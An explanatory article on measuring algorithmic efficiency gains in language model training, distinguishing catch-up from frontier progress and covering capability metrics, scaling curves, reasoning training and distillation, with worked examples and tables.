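# Catch-up and frontier-advancing efficiency gains in language model training

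## Training compute, capability and efficiency

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns from examples to continue a piece of text. Training one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, or compute, and for years developers improved models mainly by using more of it. They have also found better training methods and better data, so reaching a given level of ability now takes far less compute than it did a few years ago. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress and express it as a yearly rate, such as a threefold or sixfold annual fall in the compute needed. The term covers both using less compute to match abilities that some model already has and raising the highest ability that anyone can reach. Telling these apart requires knowing what researchers count as compute, how they score a model, and how they calculate a rate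 from the two.

### Compute and the two stages of training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, the first stage of training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9×10^24 FLOP, or nearly 10^25. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A forum user, backslashN, noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's figure counts both stages of training,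 which not every compute estimate does.

Training compute excludes much of a developer's total computing, including the experiments that lead up to a training run and inference, the computing a finished model uses to answer queries. A company could keep its training runs the same size and still spend more on research every year.

The first stage of training is pretraining. The network processes billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, and predicts what comes next. After each error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's parameters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes runs that use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but has not been specifically trained to follow instructions or solve problems.

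Post-training makes the base model useful. Part of it is more imitation, on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. The other large part is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The scores may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the answer. Reinforcement learning produced OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers made such models by adding large amounts of reinforcement learning to an existing pretrained model, at a time when pretraining runs had nearly stopped growing. Bengio and colleagues likewise found that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from using more compute when the model is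 run.

### Two ways to score a model

A claim about efficiency needs a fixed standard of performance, and two kinds are in common use.

Pretraining loss is the older one. Researchers take text that the model has not seen in training (held-out text) and record, for each token, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

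loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

where N is the number of tokens. If a model gives the right token a probability of one half every time, its loss is 0.69 in natural logarithms; at one quarter it is 1.39. Lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity with the logarithm undone, so those two models have perplexities of 2 and 4, and "log-perplexity" is simply another name for loss. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written as OpenAI's chief scientist, treats progress at this kind of compression as the main thing to track in AI.

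There is evidence that pretraining loss reflects how well a model can perform tasks. Du (2024) compared models on 12 datasets of different tasks and found that loss predicted performance regardless of model size or training data size. On some tasks, though, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold.

A capability index starts from tests instead. Single benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks with a score at the end) have a short useful life: weak models all score near zero, strong ones all score near 100%, and only those in between can be told apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, got round this by stitching about 40 benchmarks together. Their method, which the research organisation Epoch AI now uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index, comes from educational testing, where examiners have long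 had to compare students who sat different papers. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

which is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. The slope governs how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on the first and 25% on the second; a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A statistical fit finds all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from whatever scores exist, so two models can have a place on the same scale without ever having taken the same test.

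The numbers on that scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

The two standards can disagree badly, and the clearest case comes from OpenAI's own models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, written as Anthropic's chief science officer, set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. These are the values as 机器之心 reported them:

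| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so cannot affect the loss. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but a lower index score than both o1 and o3. Three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic show a smaller gain of the same kind, with their index rising from 130 to 140.5 while their loss stayed at 0.279.

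A second weakness of loss is that it depends on the text. OpenAI scored its models on a fixed set of held-out material from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Another company's text will be easier or harder to predict, and its tokenizer (the routine that cuts text into tokens) may cut it differently. The blogger thezvi (2026) makes this point about comparisons between model families in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's chart and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's, but this gap doesn't show which model is better. It is also unknown how low the loss on a given text can go, since part of any text is unpredictable even in principle. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026)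 lists this unknown minimum among the difficulties that Pachocki concedes.

The index reflects everything that improves test scores, including training aimed at particular benchmarks, which can raise a model's score by more than its general usefulness. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those that anyone can download) do this more aggressively than others, which would make their models look closer to the leading ones than they are. A highly specialised model may also get a low score despite excelling in its field. Giving each model a single number is a simplification, as Ho and colleagues say of their own method.

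The choice of capability measure therefore determines what can count as an improvement. If all of a year's progress came from reinforcement learning, there would be no efficiency gain measured by loss, but there might be a very large one measured by the index, some of it perhaps due to training for the tests.

### The scaling curve and what a better method does to it

Imagine a chart with training compute along the bottom and capability up the side. The bottom axis is logarithmic: each step to the right multiplies compute by ten, so 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP stand at equal distances. Now take one training method and train a series of models with it, each larger than the last. Their scores climb to the right, in the simplest picture along a straight line. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds the same number of points, which means that each further point costs more compute than the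 one before. (With loss on the vertical axis the line slopes down instead.)

A better method gives a second line to the left of the first. Every level of capability now takes less compute than it did, and the factor by which it takes less is the efficiency gain. An essay from Epoch AI sets out this picture and draws from it the usual definition of effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

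If a new method has an efficiency gain of 3×, a training run of 10^25 FLOP with that method reaches the same capability as a run of 3×10^25 FLOP with the old one. The new run's effective compute is 3×10^25 FLOP, although the chips performed only 10^25 operations.

The same shift can also be read vertically, as a higher score for the same compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10^25 FLOP gives a score of 130 under the old method and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. With the new method, which needs a third of the compute, a developer can reach 130 with about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or use the full 10^25 FLOP and reach 134.8, because a factor of three is 0.48 of a tenfold step and so adds 4.8 points. As long as the lines for the two methods are parallel, both figures describe the same gain, and it hardly matters which one a researcher reports.

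Real models show this shift. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found on two benchmarks that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones with the same training compute. Epoch AI's essay gives a starker example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From that comparison, the essay estimates an improvement of 2× to 5× a year. "Method" here includes the data, and the essay argues that cleaner and better-targeted data may account for most of the gain, in which case "algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name for it.

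The assumption that the lines are parallel is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared LSTMs, the standard design for text until the late 2010s, with a modern version of the Transformer, which replaced them, across a range of network sizes. The Transformer's efficiency advantage was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3×10^16 FLOP. Its line was steeper, so the gap widened as compute increased. A reported efficiency gain is therefore incomplete without the amount of compute, or the level of capability, at which it was measured. Both experiments were also tiny by current standards, so applying the result to a real training run means extending the lines by many orders of magnitude.

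### Yearly multiples, orders of magnitude and halving times

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Efficiency gains multiply, so they are often easier to work with as logarithms, which add. Two independent improvements of 2× and 1.5× together give 3×, or 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48 orders of magnitude.

Authors report rates of progress in several forms. Some give a yearly multiple, others the orders of magnitude per year, others the time in which the compute requirement halves. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, then

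halving time in months = 12 × log 2 / log r

For r = 3 this comes to 12 × 0.301 / 0.477, or about 7.6 months. The table below converts a few rates that span most of the published range. Its last column shows how much compute a result that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need in two years.

| Fall in compute per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Halving time | Needed in two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
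| 2× | 0.30 | 12 months | 2.5×10^24 |
| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 1.1×10^24 |
| 6× | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 2.8×10^23 |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 1.0×10^23 |
| 60× | 1.78 | 2.0 months | 2.8×10^21 |

Even annual rates that sound similar soon produce different total gains. After two years, 6× a year yields four times the total gain of 3× a year, and 60× a year yields 900 times the total gain of 2× a year.

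### What a rate leaves open

Ho and colleagues found that each year "we need around six times less training compute to reach the same capability". Researchers in the field usually report progress this way, for a fixed level of capability. In practice, models must already have reached that level, because nobody can observe how much compute is needed for a level no model has reached.

Suppose the claim that compute needs fall 3× a year holds exactly for a score of 130. If the whole line relating score to compute shifts left in parallel, the leading developer benefits as much as anyone. A budget of 10^26 FLOP does this year what would have taken 3×10^26 a year ago, and the best model gets better. But if only the lower part of the line shifts, small companies can reach 130 with a third of last year's compute, while the leader gets no further than before with the same 10^26 FLOP. The figure of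 3× a year is correct in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether the best model improved.

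## Two different things called algorithmic progress

Writers often switch between the two meanings without saying so. Bengio and colleagues write in one place that better algorithms have historically improved performance by 2–6× a year, and in another that models could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. Both passages start from the same estimate. *The Closing Window* (2026), on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, treats the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability as a single quantity, with a range of 3× to 60× a year.

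The 60× figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Scher wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher distinguished two rates. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for an already reached capability falls. Frontier progress is how quickly better algorithms improve the best models, given some assumption about compute growth. Scher measured only catch-up progress and called frontier progress less clearly defined. Frontier progress still needs a definition, because any forecast of what the leading companies can build depends on it.

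### The catch-up rate

Choose a capability level c, such as a score of 130 on an index. Let F(c, t) be the smallest amount of training compute with which any model had reached c by date t. Until some first date t₀ no model has reached c, and F has no value. After that it can only fall or stay where it is. With time in years,

catch-up rate at c = (F(c, t₀) / F(c, t))^(1/(t − t₀))

If the first model to score 130 took 10^25 FLOP to train, and the model that matched it with the least compute two years later took 2.5×10^23, the catch-up gain is 40× and the catch-up rate is the square root of that, about 6.3× a year. The rate for another score may be quite different over the same two years.

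Everything in the formula is in principle observable: a release date, a score and a figure for training compute, which outsiders usually have to estimate. But F depends on which models companies happened to train, and the first company to reach a given score has seldom tried to minimize compute. In an example from Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, the annual gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. Training methods did not improve fivefold in a month; Grok 4 used far more compute than it needed to reach that score. A usable catch-up rate therefore requires a long interval and a starting model that did not use excessive compute for its score.

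### The frontier rate

For the frontier, hold the leader's training compute fixed at a budget B and compare last year's methods and data with this year's. Let old(x) be the highest score that last year's methods could reach with compute x or less, and new(x) the same for this year's. Then

frontier gain = X / B, where old(X) = new(B)

X is the compute the old method would have needed to match the new one's score at the leader's budget, B. With the two methods a year apart, X/B is the frontier rate. If the leader's score does not change, X equals B and the rate is 1×, which means no progress.

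X is difficult to determine because nobody trained the model that would reveal it. The definition of effective compute has included this counterfactual from early on. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared the compute used to train models in 2018 with the compute needed to scale up 2012 models until they were equally capable. Scaling up meant more compute, the extra parameters and data that go with it, and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the answer.

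Scher points out that if somebody in 2012 had run such an enormous training job, researchers would now be measuring catch-up rather than a frontier gain. Both gains are the horizontal distance between the old method's line and the new one's on a chart of score against compute. Catch-up is measured at a score that an earlier model reached, whereas the frontier gain is measured at a score that only the new method has reached, so researchers have to infer the old method's point.

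Researchers usually infer it with a scaling law. They train models of different sizes with the old method, fit a line to the results and extend it. This takes little compute, but the extension may be wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of computer vision, early models might need arbitrary amounts of compute to match the best current ones. If the old method's scores level off below the new score, no X exists and the frontier gain has no finite value. The study found that choosing an easy or a hard threshold could change the estimated pace by about a factor of ten.

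The frontier rate also depends on what counts as the old method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that an efficiency trend means little without a fixed reference algorithm. MIT FutureTech, which produced the paper, adds that the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another. Here, the old method is the best one available a year earlier unless stated otherwise.

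Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44× by 2019. This is a catch-up gain, so it excludes whatever compute AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods. Measuring that saving would require knowing how much compute those methods would have needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and nobody had scaled them that far. Hernandez and Brown suspect that such first-time savings are often much larger than the later ones. For example, they think DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, could easily have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well.

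They still needed a frontier figure to estimate how much effective compute in the largest experiments grew between 2012 and 2018. They could not measure the frontier gain, so they used the 25× catch-up gain at AlexNet's level up to 2018 instead. Multiplying it by the 300,000-fold growth in actual compute gave a 7.5-million-fold increase. They stated this substitution openly and thought 25× was probably too low. Later users of catch-up figures have not always been as explicit.

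### Access and performance effects

An earlier pair of terms comes close to these two rates. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe an access effect and a performance effect. Their model starts from money. An investment of i dollars buys a number of operations, and the operations produce a performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h stands for what hardware delivers per dollar and f_a for the efficiency of the algorithms. Both improve with time. The access effect is that a given performance takes less and less investment, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields more and more performance. On a chart the curve moves left and up at once.

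The model measures spending in dollars, so cheaper chips contribute to both effects. The catch-up and frontier rates are measured in operations, so they leave out chip prices. Pilz and colleagues also express the performance effect as a gain in performance, whereas the frontier rate converts the higher score into the compute at which the old method's line reaches that score.

They use the model to explain why followers may not catch up with the leader even as efficiency improvements spread. A large investor reaches a capability first. A company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual does, but by then the large investor has advanced further. This assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that all developers get each improvement equally, and that nobody can use a model they did not train.

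Pilz and colleagues also assume that an improvement helps at every budget, so in their model the access effect always comes with a performance effect. But the model doesn't fix the relative sizes of the two effects. It allows an improvement that makes training ten times more efficient for a small developer and only one percent more efficient for the largest. Pilz and colleagues discuss a performance ceiling as one such case. Once classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, the leaders had almost nothing left to gain from greater efficiency, while everyone else could still approach the same ceiling with less compute.

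### The same catch-up, two different frontiers

GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Suppose a leader reaches 150 with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later a follower reaches 150 with 10^25 FLOP. The catch-up rate at 150 is then 10× per year. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points under the old method.

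Suppose the leader then uses the follower's method with its full 10^26 FLOP. If the method works as well at that scale, the leader scores 160, which would previously have taken 10^27 FLOP. But the method may not help at that scale, in which case the leader still scores 150.

| | Method also helps the leader | Method helps only the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that first reached 150 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
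| Least compute for 150 a year later | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Catch-up rate at 150 | 10× | 10× |
| Leader's best score with 10^26, a year later | 150 → 160 | 150 → 150 |
| Compute the old method needs for that score | 10^27 | 10^26 |
| Frontier rate | 10× | 1× |

The follower's model alone is not enough to tell which column is correct, and more models that score 150 on less compute would not help. The data also fit intermediate cases and frontier rates above 10×. For example, if the method's advantage grew with scale, the leader might reach 170, which would previously have taken 10^28 FLOP, making the frontier rate 100×. The frontier rate can therefore be higher or lower than the catch-up rate.

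A second model from the leader, trained with the same compute and the new method, would settle the matter if there were also a reliable trend line for the old method. Leaders rarely provide this. They usually raise compute and improve their methods together, so a higher score reflects both.

### When the two rates agree

The two rates coincide if a single factor g describes the improvement everywhere, so that

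new(x) = old(g × x) for every x

Reaching each level c then takes 1/g of the compute it used to, so the catch-up gain is g. With budget B, the leader can now do what used to take g × B, so the frontier gain is also g. In practice, this holds only if four conditions are met.

One assumption is that the gain is equal at all scales. Ho and colleagues make it in their main estimate, which models capability as C = k × ln(F) + b, where F is compute. The slope k is fixed, and better methods raise only b. On their original scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65, they estimate k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297. Each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, and capability at fixed compute rises by about 0.3 points. Both results follow from the same two numbers only because k is fixed. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this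 assumption, and the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs suggests that it does not always hold.

The method must also work when no stronger model exists. A follower can train on the outputs of the leader's model, but the leader has no better model to learn from. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a company with little compute to become more efficient: develop better algorithms and data faster than its richer rivals, replicate what the rivals have found, or use the rivals' models. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking them, and the other two mainly help it catch up.

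Using catch-up to measure frontier progress also assumes that leaders and followers have the same methods. Pilz and colleagues relax this assumption, noting that OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If a leader keeps an improvement secret, its frontier advances faster than the followers' models suggest. Catch-up can also overstate frontier progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by as much as 61× in the compute they need for a given capability. If an inefficient developer reaches a capability level first and an efficient one reaches it next, the measured catch-up may be large even though nobody has invented anything.

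Finally, the score has to measure capability consistently across models and score levels. If the follower has trained for the tests, its model may be weaker than the leader's was at the same score of 150, and the catch-up gain would be overstated. Estimating the frontier gain also requires converting points into compute. If gaining 10 points takes ten times as much compute between 140 and 150 but thirty times as much between 150 and 160, then extrapolating from the lower range understates the leader's gain.

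All four conditions are unlikely to hold at once, and some evidence suggests that they do not. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* attributes advances at the frontier mainly to greater training compute. In its data, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic improvements contributed 7.5×. It finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier.

### Reasoning training

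Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning gave OpenAI's o1 abilities that no earlier model had. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of 10× more pretraining compute to match o1 on three science and mathematics benchmarks. This is a frontier gain as defined above, because it compares o1 with a hypothetical model trained with GPT-4o's recipe and more compute, whose performance is estimated from a scaling relationship.

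A catch-up rate at o1's level includes none of that 10×, because it is measured from o1 onward. It does include the gain that followed, when the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to match o1 within months using less training compute. OpenAI had described this sequence in 2020, using the semiconductor industry's terms "tick" and "tock". A new capability (the tick) typically takes a lot of compute to obtain, and refined versions of it (the tock) then become much more efficient.

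The gain can still appear in catch-up data at lower capability levels, because a developer can apply reasoning training to a smaller pretrained model and match an older, larger model trained without it. The same innovation may therefore produce a frontier gain one year and a catch-up gain the next, and multiplying the two rates would count it twice.

Part of the 10× improvement comes from the extra compute a reasoning model uses to produce each answer. The figure also depends on the use of benchmarks, because a loss measured at the end of pretraining, before any reasoning training, could not capture the gain.

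### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is a harder case because it was stronger than its predecessor and probably cheaper to train. Each earlier GPT was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Continuing that pattern would have required 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute than it had for GPT-4.5.

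Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to reasoning training, which can achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks they were not yet mature enough at that scale and that competition left little time for the necessary experiments.

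GPT-5 passed GPT-4.5's level of capability on less compute, which is a catch-up gain at that level. It is also a frontier gain. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference about as large as the best models' gain in a year. Unusually, the developer had actually scaled up the old method, giving GPT-4.5 ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, found that GPT-4.5 scored about where a trend fitted to Meta's Llama 3 models would put it, or slightly better, so there is little reason to dismiss it as a botched training run that made its successor look good.

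With the slope of 0.168, the gap of 0.56 points means that the old method would have needed roughly 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to match GPT-5. The slopes for the three separate Llama families give anything from 16 to 106 times, and OpenAI's models may not follow any of them. The estimate depends even more on which old method is used for comparison. OpenAI's o3, which already had reasoning training, scored 2.51, only 0.14 points below GPT-5. That gap corresponds to a factor of 2.3, before accounting for any difference in compute between o3 and GPT-5.

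The comparison also depends on which compute is counted. Epoch AI counts only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5 did. Epoch AI also asks whether a model's training compute should include that of a larger model that generated data for it. If GPT-4.5 had generated data for GPT-5, and all of GPT-4.5's compute were added to GPT-5's, the total would be more than GPT-4.5's alone but less than twice as much. There would then be no catch-up gain at GPT-4.5's level. Most of the frontier gain of 0.56 points would remain, because doubling compute adds only about 0.12 points at the same slope.

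### A small distilled model

Suppose a student model reaches 150 with 10^25 FLOP by training on the answers of a teacher that took 10^26. The catch-up gain is 10×, counting only the student's own training. This is the right figure for estimating how many companies can build such a model, because the teacher already exists and followers will use it if they can. The frontier gain is 1×, because the student could not have reached 150 with so little compute without the teacher, and the two together took 1.1×10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the teacher alone.

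Whether to include distilled models in a data set therefore depends on which rate is being measured. Scher was estimating the catch-up rate and so included them. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main estimate because they were interested in how capability depends on the compute of the final training run, especially for leading models. They concede that distilled models are hard to separate from the rest. Companies often do not disclose how they trained a model, and even o3, among the strongest models of its time, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

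## Distillation: copying a stronger model

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. It can cut the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability several-fold or more. The size of the saving depends on what the student gets from the teacher, which may be probabilities, finished text or grades, and on how much of the teacher's compute an analyst counts toward the student's total.

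### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A network gives every possible next token a probability, but the pretraining loss uses only the one for the token that actually came next. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks on the whole set of probabilities that a larger network or group of networks gave. They worked with images and speech, but the method carries over to text, with tokens as the possible answers:

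distillation loss = −Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to that token. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher put all its probability on the token that actually came next, the formula would reduce to the ordinary pretraining loss.

An example sentence from Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, helps to explain why this teaches more per token. It begins "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", and BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, finds "day" and "life" the likeliest endings, with a little probability left for words such as "story". Suppose, with invented numbers, that these three are the only possible words and that the actual text continues with "life". Training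 pushes each word's score by the target probability minus the student's current one:

| Word | Teacher | Student | Push from the raw text | Push from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| day | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| life | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.80 | +0.10 |
| story | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.20 |

Training on the raw text sharply lowers the student's probability for "day", even though it is the best guess, because this author wrote a different word. Over many similar passages, the updates average out to roughly the right ones. A teacher with accurate probabilities supplies that average in a single example, so the student needs fewer examples and fewer operations to learn the same thing.

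Distillation can have a large effect. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after normal training, but only 74 when Hinton and colleagues also trained it to match a larger network, which made 67. In speech recognition, a student trained on 3% of the data with a teacher's probabilities classified 57.0% of audio frames correctly, compared with 58.9% for a network trained normally on all the data.

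When a teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer, the student learns little from the rest. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the scores used to compute the probabilities by a number called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 20, two wrong answers whose probabilities differed by a factor of 1,000 differ by a factor of only 1.4. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best language model students at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

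### DistilBERT

Sanh and colleagues used this method in 2019 to compress BERT into DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million. DistilBERT scored 77.0 on a collection of nine language tasks, 97% of BERT's score of 79.5. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts DistilBERT's training compute at 3% of BERT's, and a later Epoch AI essay describes this as a 30- to 40-fold reduction.

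The 3% seems to be a mistake. Sanh and colleagues compared DistilBERT's training only with that of RoBERTa, which took much more compute to train than DistilBERT's teacher, BERT. DistilBERT took eight chips for about 90 hours, or about 720 chip-hours, which is 2.9% of the 24,576 chip-hours RoBERTa took on 1,024 chips for a day.

DistilBERT also started with parameters from BERT's training, because Sanh and colleagues built it from every second layer of BERT. When it started from random parameters instead, its score was 3.7 points lower. Even with this advantage, DistilBERT reached only 97% of BERT's score, and on one of the nine tasks it got 59.9 where BERT got 69.3. It therefore doesn't count as a catch-up gain, but it does show how much of the useful training signal came from the teacher. Removing the teacher's probabilities from the training lowered the score by 2.96 points, while removing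 the ordinary task of predicting the actual word lowered it by only 0.31.

### Text and reasoning that a teacher writes

Outsiders can rarely see a leading model's full probabilities, but they can collect text it writes and train a student to predict that text in the ordinary way. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. According to *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, a student given enough text approaches the result of training on the full probabilities, because each token is a sample from them.

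A single sample from the teacher carries less information than the teacher's full set of probabilities. Training on samples reduces training compute mostly because of their subject matter. Most web text has little to do with the tasks developers care about, and it often omits the steps that led to an answer. A teacher can produce as many worked solutions as a developer wants, on chosen subjects, with the intermediate steps written out (a reasoning trace).

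DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, using about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, to train existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and one science test (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
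| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. The gap between these estimates is a reason not to generalise from either. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but calls the evidence patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with six times fewer tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time in head-to-head comparisons, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

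Developers also mix model-written text, or synthetic data, into pretraining. In an extreme case, GPT-4o wrote so much of the training text for Microsoft's Phi-4 that generating it took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model, according to Epoch AI. For Kimi K2, a Chinese model, other models wrote entire practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

### Grading the student and its data

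A student model that only imitates a teacher's finished outputs gets no practice at recovering from mistakes. If it makes an early error that the teacher never makes, it ends up in situations its training did not cover. Reinforcement learning avoids this by training the student on its own attempts, but it usually gives a single score for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long.

Thinking Machines combined the two approaches. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and assigns its own probability to every token. The student then receives a penalty for each one:

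penalty = log p_S(token) − log p_T(token)

The penalty is highest where the student thought a token likely and the teacher thought it unlikely. In one example, the student answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan by doing the arithmetic, overlooking that ice melts. The penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding tokens.

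Feedback on every token can save a lot of compute. Alibaba's Qwen3 team used this method to raise a model's AIME score from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, whereas reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, a student went from 60% to 70% with about 1.7×10^20 FLOP, half of it for the teacher's grading. By extrapolation, training the student to 70% on teacher-written text would have taken 1.5×10^21 FLOP, so the saving is 9× if somebody has already published suitable text. If not, the teacher would need another 3.4×10^21 FLOP to write it, which raises the saving to 30×. Neither figure includes the teacher's training.

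A strong model can also grade text that the student did not write. Developers use models to judge candidate training data and discard the worst of it. The student still learns from human text, but training uses fewer operations on passages that would have taught it little. Developers can reuse the same grades for many training runs.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Some developers used to report that distillation during pretraining produced better models, while others reported worse ones. Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, tried to settle when it helps by training models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's pretraining loss to within about 1% from the student's size, the amount of text it trains on and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data affected the student's loss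 only through the teacher's loss.

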